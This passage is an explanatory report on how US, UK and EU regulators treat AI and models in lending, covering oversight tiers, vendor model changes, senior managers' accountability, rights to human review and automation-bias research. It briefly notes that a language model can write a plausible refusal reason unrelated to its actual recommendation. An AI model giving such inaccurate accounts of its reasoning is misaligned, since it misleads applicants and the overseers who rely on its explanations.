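On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products, so the bakery's bank could keep every step described above. But the agencies now stress that each bank should fit these practices to its size and to how it uses models.

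The 2026 guidance also narrowed the definition of a model, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists among the most important changes. A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A bank's equivalent of Cigna's PxDx list, which flags claims by simple matching, would probably fall outside this definition however many customers it affected.

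The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may also need it if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

The largest change is in legal force. The agencies state that the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. SR 11-7 was also guidance and not a regulation. However, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says that the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor of the federal government) concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

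Regulators and banks gave several reasons for the change. The OCC (2026) cited the aims of reducing unnecessary burden and focusing examinations on risk. The Federal Reserve's letter, quoted in *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the update, saying that the old guidance predated major changes in technology, yet examiners often used it to judge banks' AI (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). According to the American Banker piece, applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models also created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

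### The gap for language models and agents

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would soon ask for information about how banks use it. The guidance therefore covered the statistical model behind the bakery's 14% score but, oddly, not a language model that read the bakery's accounts and advised the officer. The statistical model behaves the same way until someone retrains it, while the language model's behaviour is much harder to predict.

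The American Banker contributor supports removing a framework that didn't fit but sees a risk in putting nothing in its place, since examiners will still ask questions about these systems. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), he argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The laws on lending and payments had never stopped applying to AI, but banks had no agreed standard for how much testing of a language model was enough.

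### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. An executive order published in October made "super intelligence" the federal government's term for what it used to call AI, so the term includes a program that summarises documents and does not imply a machine that far surpasses people. The framework (OCC, 2026) focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance continues to cover other models, so a single loan file may fall under both. According to the law firm Jones Day, in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

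The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, however simple the technology. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The principle also fills a second gap, because the April definition of a model excludes many rule-based programs.

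The OCC groups sixteen topics under six pillars:

- **Purpose:** what the system may do.
- **Risk:** what happens if its output or action is unfit for that purpose.
- **Control:** what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- **Resilience:** how the bank detects and contains a failure, recovers from it and keeps working meanwhile.
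- **Assurance:** what evidence shows that the controls still work.

A clear purpose makes the other five easier to check. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state a system's limits in terms they can test. "Helps with lending" is too vague, but an auditor can check "summarises documents and does not recommend a decision" against the system's records. The OCC adds that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result seems reasonable. This is sensible, because if nobody has tested a system for recommending loans, one good recommendation is little evidence that the next will be good.

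The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Greenberg Traurig explains in its National Law Review summary that either person may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action. Oversight can be ineffective when people have too many approvals to handle or too little time to intervene, as the reported caseloads of Cigna's doctors suggest.

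The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and notes that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it. A bank could write the same sentence whether its reviewer had read every page or only skimmed them, so an examiner would need to see more evidence of the review.

### Three systems in one lending department

A bank may choose a system's tier by considering the consequences of a decision and whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers and finances, and how independently the system acts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors: sensitive data, whether the bank can explain an output, where the system came from, what it has permission to do, and which other systems depend on it. The list doesn't include how soon errors are discovered, although a wrong refusal may never be. The OCC sets no scoring formula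 or fixed controls for each tier.

The table summarises the tiers as Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports them. All the classifications are illustrative.

| Tier | Typical system | Some of the OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself, with a large effect that is hard or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments, release of fraud holds |
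| 2: High | Acts directly under human monitoring, or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data and a reversible result | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data and stays under full human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from staff |

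Suppose the bakery's bank has a drafting tool that turns accounts and tax returns into a credit memo, the internal report on a loan application. The tool resembles the OCC's Tier 3 example because it reads a customer's finances, whereas one that only polished staff emails might belong in Tier 4. An examiner might ask whether each figure in the memo links to its source, whether an officer opens any of the links, and whether the bank stores customers' data in the tool's logs. If officers have started asking the tool whether to approve the loan, they are using it beyond its original purpose, and it probably no longer fits its tier.

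AI-assisted underwriting, in which the AI recommends a decision and an officer makes it, is one of the OCC's Tier 2 examples. A bank might argue for Tier 3 because an officer approves every loan, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the officer's role. Crowell & Moring warn that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to support such a claim, and that the person's role should be more than "a nominal click". An examiner could ask how long officers spend on each file, how often they override the AI, and whether the overrides turned out well.

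The examiner might also ask for the bank's reasons for refusing the bakery. American lenders generally have to give refused applicants the main reasons, at least on request. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that one of the OCC's factors is whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a refusal notice. If the lawsuit lowered the bakery's score and the notice mentions the lawsuit, the owner can send the bank the court's letter. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation. The examiner could ask the bank to remove the lawsuit from the file and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes.

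Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1 because the applicant gets an answer before anyone at the bank has checked it. The examiner would want to know how quickly someone can stop the system. If it decides 10 applications a minute and a fault goes unnoticed for 45 minutes, 450 applicants receive decisions the bank can't rely on. A limit of 3 decisions a minute would reduce this to 135.

The bank could also install a circuit breaker, which stops the system automatically under set conditions. If the system normally refuses 40% of applicants, 20 refusals in a row will almost never occur by chance. If the system began refusing everyone, a breaker set at that number would stop it after about two minutes. A fault that affected only bakeries wouldn't trigger the breaker, so the examiner might ask how the bank would find everyone affected by such an error, correct their cases, and have someone independent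 confirm that it had done both.

### What an examiner can do about a weak answer

The framework creates no new enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it, but a departure from the framework is not enough to justify one. Crowell & Moring explain that, under rules in force since 2 November 2026, the OCC needs an actual violation of a banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rules' criteria for material financial risk.

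Suppose a bank has never tested its AI customer-service agent, and the agent quotes a wrong fee to thousands of people. The bank may have broken consumer protection law, so an examiner may be able to demand changes. If she had discovered the lack of testing before the agent misquoted the fee, she could have raised a concern, but to demand changes she would have had to prove material financial risk. Small harms to individual customers might not meet that standard, because it concerns the bank's losses more than its customers' losses.

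Law firms nevertheless advise banks to list their AI systems, record each one's purpose and keep evidence of human review. This advice has some basis, although the firms earn money from it. Crowell & Moring cite a Reuters report from October that all three federal banking agencies were asking about banks' AI controls, and state supervisors had published their own examination framework in September.

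### When the vendor changes the model

A validator who tests the bakery bank's statistical model in March can expect the same model in April, but a language model bought from a vendor may change overnight. The bank's own staff can also change the language model's behaviour by editing its instructions, and its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems.

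Suppose the bank tests the drafting tool on 500 old files and finds serious errors in 2% of its memos. The vendor then updates the model, and the rate rises to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would need to check about 390 new memos. Checking 20 a day would take four weeks, and by then the vendor may have updated the model again.

An update can do harm even if it leaves the error rate unchanged. For example, the old version might have misread handwritten accounts, so the bank sent those files to a second officer. If the new version reads handwriting well but confuses companies with similar names, the bank's selective review would cover the wrong files, and officers who had learned when to doubt the tool would have to learn again.

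Predictions of default are even harder to monitor. If the vendor replaces its model every six months and defaults take eighteen months to appear, the vendor will have replaced it three times before the bank learns how its first loans turned out.

The bank can detect many changes faster by keeping a fixed set of test files and running them through each new version. The validator reads only the answers that differ from the previous version's. She should run each file several times before launch to learn how much the answers vary without an update. She should also withhold the files from the vendor, which might otherwise train its model on them, and add recent files as the bank's applicants change.

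Another AI could compare the answers, and the OCC's framework includes using a language model as a judge. But the AI judge in the *FinVerify* tests accepted most of the wrong answers, so the validator should first test her AI judge on errors she already knows about.

All this is easier if the bank knows when the model will change. An article in the National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank may test, restrict or stop using their systems. Mayer Brown suggests writing the system's limits into the contract, including exactly when an agent must stop and ask a person. A bank could also ask to keep the old version until the new one passes its tests.

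According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, a bank generally stays accountable for managing the risks of a system even when someone else builds or runs it. A vendor's product may itself run on another company's model, and the bank may have no contract with that company. If that company changes the model, the bank and the vendor may both be unaware of it. The bank can still run some of its test files every night, whether or not anyone has announced an update.

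## Personal responsibility of senior managers in British finance

When a vendor's model goes wrong, American regulators hold the bank accountable, while British regulators can also take action against the executive in charge. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to penalise bank executives who said a failure lay outside their own area. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

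### How the regime assigns responsibility

Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start the job. The firm must also submit a statement of responsibilities for each of them, covering areas such as retail lending or technology. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as mortgage advisers, are fit for their roles. Basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with skill and care, apply to nearly everyone at the firm.

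Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

An early version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the duty took effect. A bad result alone is therefore not enough for a penalty. The regulator has to consider what the manager knew or should have known at the time. A manager may delegate work, but has to choose a suitable person and supervise the work.

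### A lending tool that goes wrong

British lenders must assess whether applicants can afford a personal loan before they lend. Suppose a bank buys an AI tool that estimates this. In March the vendor updates the model, and the new version starts to count transfers between a customer's own accounts as income. The bank receives 1,000 applications a week and approves 400. For 17 weeks, until a debt charity complains, 15% of the borrowers it approves can't afford their loans, a total of 1,020 people.

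A loan officer approved every one of these loans. But her target of 200 applications a day left her 2.4 minutes for each, and going through an applicant's bank statements takes about ten minutes. The bank would have needed more than four officers to check the statements for every application, and it had one. Her review was nominal because someone above her had decided how many people to employ.

Several executives might have to answer for this, each for a different part of the failure.

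| Executive | Area of responsibility | What she would want to be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail lending | Loan decisions, staffing and targets | She knew how long officers had per file, had their decisions tested, and set a point at which lending would stop |
| Chief operations officer | Technology and suppliers | The vendor had to announce updates, and staff tested each new version |
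| Chief risk officer | Independent validation | Her team tested the tool, reported its weaknesses and could restrict its use |
| Chief executive | The whole firm | She left no gaps between the other three and acted on warnings |

The FCA and PRA do not think firms need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this will probably leave the focus in many firms on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology. In this example, the chief operations officer could have insisted on notice of the update, but she did not set the officer's target. If the statements of responsibilities list "technology" and "lending" but do not specify who is responsible for the affordability tool, each executive can blame the other.

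The head of lending could have had someone check 50 approved loans a week against bank statements, which takes about eight hours. She didn't need to read loan files herself or understand the model's code. If the bank normally expected 2% of loans to be unaffordable, and she stopped lending to investigate whenever a week's sample contained four or more, she would get about one false alarm a year. If 15% of loans were unaffordable, she would have a 95% chance of stopping the tool in the first week, after about 60 bad loans instead of 1,020. A regulator could fairly ask why nobody ran such a quick check. If she had run it and the samples had missed the problem by chance, she would have a good defence even though the bank broke the rules.

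### The guidance that Parliament asked for

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach in a report on AI in financial services. According to Aveni (2026), a software vendor, the report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers must have about AI.

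*FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that month that lawyers were asking for much the same thing. Some in the industry went further, arguing that it was unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The demand for clarity was fairly new. When the regulators asked in 2022, respondents thought existing governance and the senior managers regime were enough to deal with AI risks, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023).

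In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the "wait and see" charge on the Bank's behalf. She cited the PRA's 2023 principles for managing model risk and its decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026. She responded to the committee's recommendations on stress tests and technology suppliers, but not on senior managers, a matter for the FCA.

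The FCA promised in March to publish examples of good and poor practice. It ruled out new AI regulations, saying in a blog post quoted by FOW (2026) that it would rely on existing frameworks.

### Where the Mills Review expects strain

Meanwhile, the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing FCA official, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five levels of AI autonomy, based on what is left for the person to do. The lending examples in the table are invented.

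| Level | Lending example | Mills's view of the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | An officer has the AI add up an applicant's income | Works well |
| 2: Collaborator | The officer and the AI write a credit memo together | Works well |
| 3: Consultant | The AI recommends a decision and the officer makes it | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI |
| 4: Approver | The AI prepares the loan and the officer authorises it | Oversight gets harder |
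| 5: Observer | The AI lends within limits while the officer monitors results | Human control is hard to demonstrate |

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but many were working out how to comply with it as they automate. He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and thinks this would make firms more confident about using autonomous AI. He also thinks personal liability restrains firms that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing fast.

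The regime probably comes under strain at a lower level than Mills expects. At the invented bank, the officer formally made every decision, so the tool was at level 3, where he expects the regime to work well. The regime failed because she had no time to disagree with the tool. The time per case and the rate of useful overrides may give a regulator a better measure of human control than the tool's level.

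### What the FCA published in October

The FCA published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who run the system.

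Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. Staff then had no clear way to raise problems, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, although 86% now use AI, according to a survey by the regulators.

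The FCA also warned against relying too much on human review. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that manual checks can turn into box-ticking, or create a false sense of comfort while the problems in the model remain. Mondaq adds that a firm relying on people to stop bad outcomes should consider whether to change the AI itself. If the head of lending hired four more officers but left the faulty income calculation in place, the hiring might not count as a reasonable step.

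The committee received only partial guidance before the deadline. The FCA's publication covers reasonable steps, but its examples are illustrative and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Each firm still has to judge what is proportionate, so the head of lending can't learn from the publication whether checking 50 files a week is enough. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

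There is a case against setting a fixed minimum. It would be too low for some tools and pointless for others, and firms might stop thinking once they had met it. But the FCA could publish worked examples and explain why a manager's checks would or would not have been sufficient. It has said it will update the material as the technology changes.

Singapore has put more emphasis than Britain on how firms manage AI risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025 make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. The authority also expects each firm to keep an inventory of its AI and to rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. In separate guidelines from 2020, it asked firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions. Neither set creates a personal legal duty like the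 British one, though the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk.

### Whether accountability makes people check

The best-known experiment on this question comes from aviation psychology. For *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that monitored the instruments. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed a problem or recommended something the instruments contradicted. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance.

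Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. A bank that judges its officer by whether she gets through 200 applications a day is holding her accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

In an earlier experiment by largely the same team, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because more careful pilots feel more responsible.

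In both experiments, people made the decisions themselves, whereas a head of lending answers for thousands of decisions that other people make. Her accountability can only prevent errors if it leads her to give her officers more time, better information or the authority to stop the tool. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, most of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

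Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain to someone well informed, whose opinion they don't know, how they reached a decision. People who know what the other person wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did.

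This suggests judging people by their process rather than the outcome, but a later experiment complicates that advice. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but they were worse at sharing useful knowledge. Those judged on both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

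The duty of responsibility also combines accountability for outcomes with accountability for process. It applies only after a bad outcome, namely a breach by the firm, but the regulator then judges the manager's process. The forecasters found out whether they had been right, but a bank can't find this out for the applicants it refuses. Accountability for outcomes therefore does little about errors that nobody sees. If the tool had wrongly refused 1,020 people, there might have been no complaint and no investigation.

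Personal liability can also lead senior managers to produce paperwork instead of checking the AI. The manager faces the penalty, but the bank pays for whatever she does to avoid it. She may have a sample of loans reviewed each week, or she may hold a monthly meeting and record in the minutes that she "challenged" the tool. Keeping minutes costs less and never gives her a reason to stop lending. A regulator could distinguish the two by asking what she changed as a result.

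### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. She argues that the human operator can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on operators who had misleading instruments.

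The loan officer is in this position. Her name is on all 1,020 loans, and the bank could discipline her for careless approvals without changing her target. The conduct rules apply to her too. Courts can reasonably punish a lawyer who signs a brief with invented cases, because she could have looked them up before filing. The loan officer had time to check only some of the bank statements.

The usual reply is that responsibility does more good when senior managers hold it. The head of lending decides how many officers to employ, what their targets are, and when the bank must stop using the tool. If she is the one who may be fined, she has a reason to change these things, which the officer has no power to change. On this view, the senior managers regime is a remedy for the problem Elish describes.

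That is persuasive only as long as the manager actually controls these decisions. If the chief executive refuses to pay for more officers, the head of lending may become the crumple zone herself, unless she can show that she asked for them and warned what would happen without them. Mills expects accountability at his fifth level to remain clear but become harder to exercise, which is close to Elish's description of a crumple zone. A manager who can't stop a vendor from changing its model can still limit how many loans the tool makes before someone checks a sample. If she can't do that either, the reasonable step may be not to use the tool.

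### What enforcement has tested

There appears to be no published case in which a British regulator has penalised a senior manager over an AI system. The closest precedent is an ordinary computer failure at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. The PRA relied on a conduct rule for senior managers, not on the duty of responsibility.

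The case suggests that a manager can't simply accept a supplier's assurance that a system is ready. But TSB's system had obviously failed, so the question was what Abarca should have done beforehand. With an AI lending tool, the regulator might first have to establish, loan by loan, that the decisions were wrong, perhaps using a version of the model that the vendor has since replaced. The PRA took five years to decide Abarca's case. At that pace, managers would not learn until 2031 what a regulator considers reasonable steps for an AI tool that failed in 2026.

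## The European right to human review of credit decisions

European Union (EU) law gives some refused credit applicants a right to human review. British regulators can fine a manager whose lending tool goes wrong, but the fine doesn't give applicants that right. The EU right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret this article in December 2023, in a case about a German credit score.

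### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she went to court.

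If SCHUFA were right that it had decided nothing, it would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA's software does automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

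This makes the override rate legally important. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's limit and the bank refuses 980 of them. An officer may have signed every refusal, but the score evidently played the determining role. The CJEU did not say how low the refusal rate must be before the score no longer plays that role. Even if the bank approved 300 of the 1,000, a court might ask whether a person had considered those applications or a second program had let them through.

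The case concerned a score from an outside company. For scores that a bank calculates itself, European data-protection authorities had already stated in guidelines revised in 2018 that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

Article 22 still allows a lender to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights belong to people, not companies, so the bakery's owner has them if she borrows in her own name, but an incorporated bakery does not.

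### What applicants can find out

An applicant can't contest a decision effectively if she doesn't know the reasons for it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the credit-scoring company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

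The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has actually lived there for four, she would then know to send proof of that.

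The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible reason that a language model made up. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

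In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would settle a long dispute in lenders' favour over the word "necessary", but applicants would keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

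A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a broader right to ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. The right applies even if the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid the duty by pointing out that an officer signed the refusal.

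### What the AI Act asks of credit scoring

The GDPR mainly helps people after a refusal, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements that AI systems must meet before anyone uses them. The Act classes AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

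Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

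The division of responsibility between developer and bank is awkward because the developer has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bank decides how many files they review. A warning on the screen won't help much if an officer has two minutes per applicant. It would also be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular refusal, since nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

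*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions that other researchers consider necessary for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 deal directly with power and knowledge. Tiredness and motivation depend heavily on workloads and targets, for which the Act sets no figures.

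Faas and colleagues held workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its grades. Although grading differs from lending, a bank that gives a loan officer a queue of AI scores and tells her simply to oversee them could expect similar complaints.

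### Bankers and recruiters with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent an AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played the applicants. For the hiring task, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount or nothing.

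The researchers trained two kinds of AI on these results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI received neither fact. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly gave them the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

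The professionals largely ignored both the fair AI and the generic one. Even when the AI favoured one applicant most strongly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They did not follow the fair AI more often than the generic one.

| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
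| Lending: units repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Bankers would have roughly doubled their profit on each loan by following the AI. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers tested the AI on the same applicants they had trained it on. Still, the professionals without AI did no better than random selection would have.

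The generic AI influenced choices despite the low rate of agreement. It made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI. Without AI, the professionals as a whole had favoured women, although the bankers showed no clear preference. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that the generic AI replaced this preference with discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the full study makes a more limited claim, that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

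The professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a particular nationality or gender chose applicants of that nationality or gender more often. The effect was about the same with either AI and with no AI. Gender and nationality therefore still influenced decisions when they were removed from the AI's data.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, but the study mainly compared professionals using AI with people working without it. The professionals rejected so many of the generic AI's recommendations that there was probably less discrimination than if it had decided alone. They did this by ignoring good and bad advice alike, which is poor oversight. Article 14's warning about automation bias would not have helped them much, because they relied on the AI too little to benefit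 from its accuracy.

The professionals' own accounts would not have revealed this. Those who used the generic AI rated it just as fair as others rated the fair AI, and those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more often than the rest. A bank may therefore learn little about how its officers use AI by surveying them.

### What the professionals wanted from their employers

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. They thought they could judge individual circumstances and personal qualities better than an AI, and they doubted that it could assess an interview.

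They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A bank can't count on such people to resist a discriminatory system that appears to serve its goals. Because they defer to their employer, a clear written rule from the bank might change their behaviour, but the experiment did not test this.

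Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides and auditing final decisions. Suppose a bank's AI recommends loans for 60% of German applicants and 60% of equally creditworthy Italians. If officers then override it mostly to refuse Italians, the final approval rates might be 60% and 52%, a gap that an audit of the AI alone would miss.

### Whether a duty of oversight can make things worse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such a duty can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. If lawmakers still treat human oversight as protection, public bodies can adopt faulty systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Like Elish, he warns that the overseer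 may take the blame when something goes wrong.

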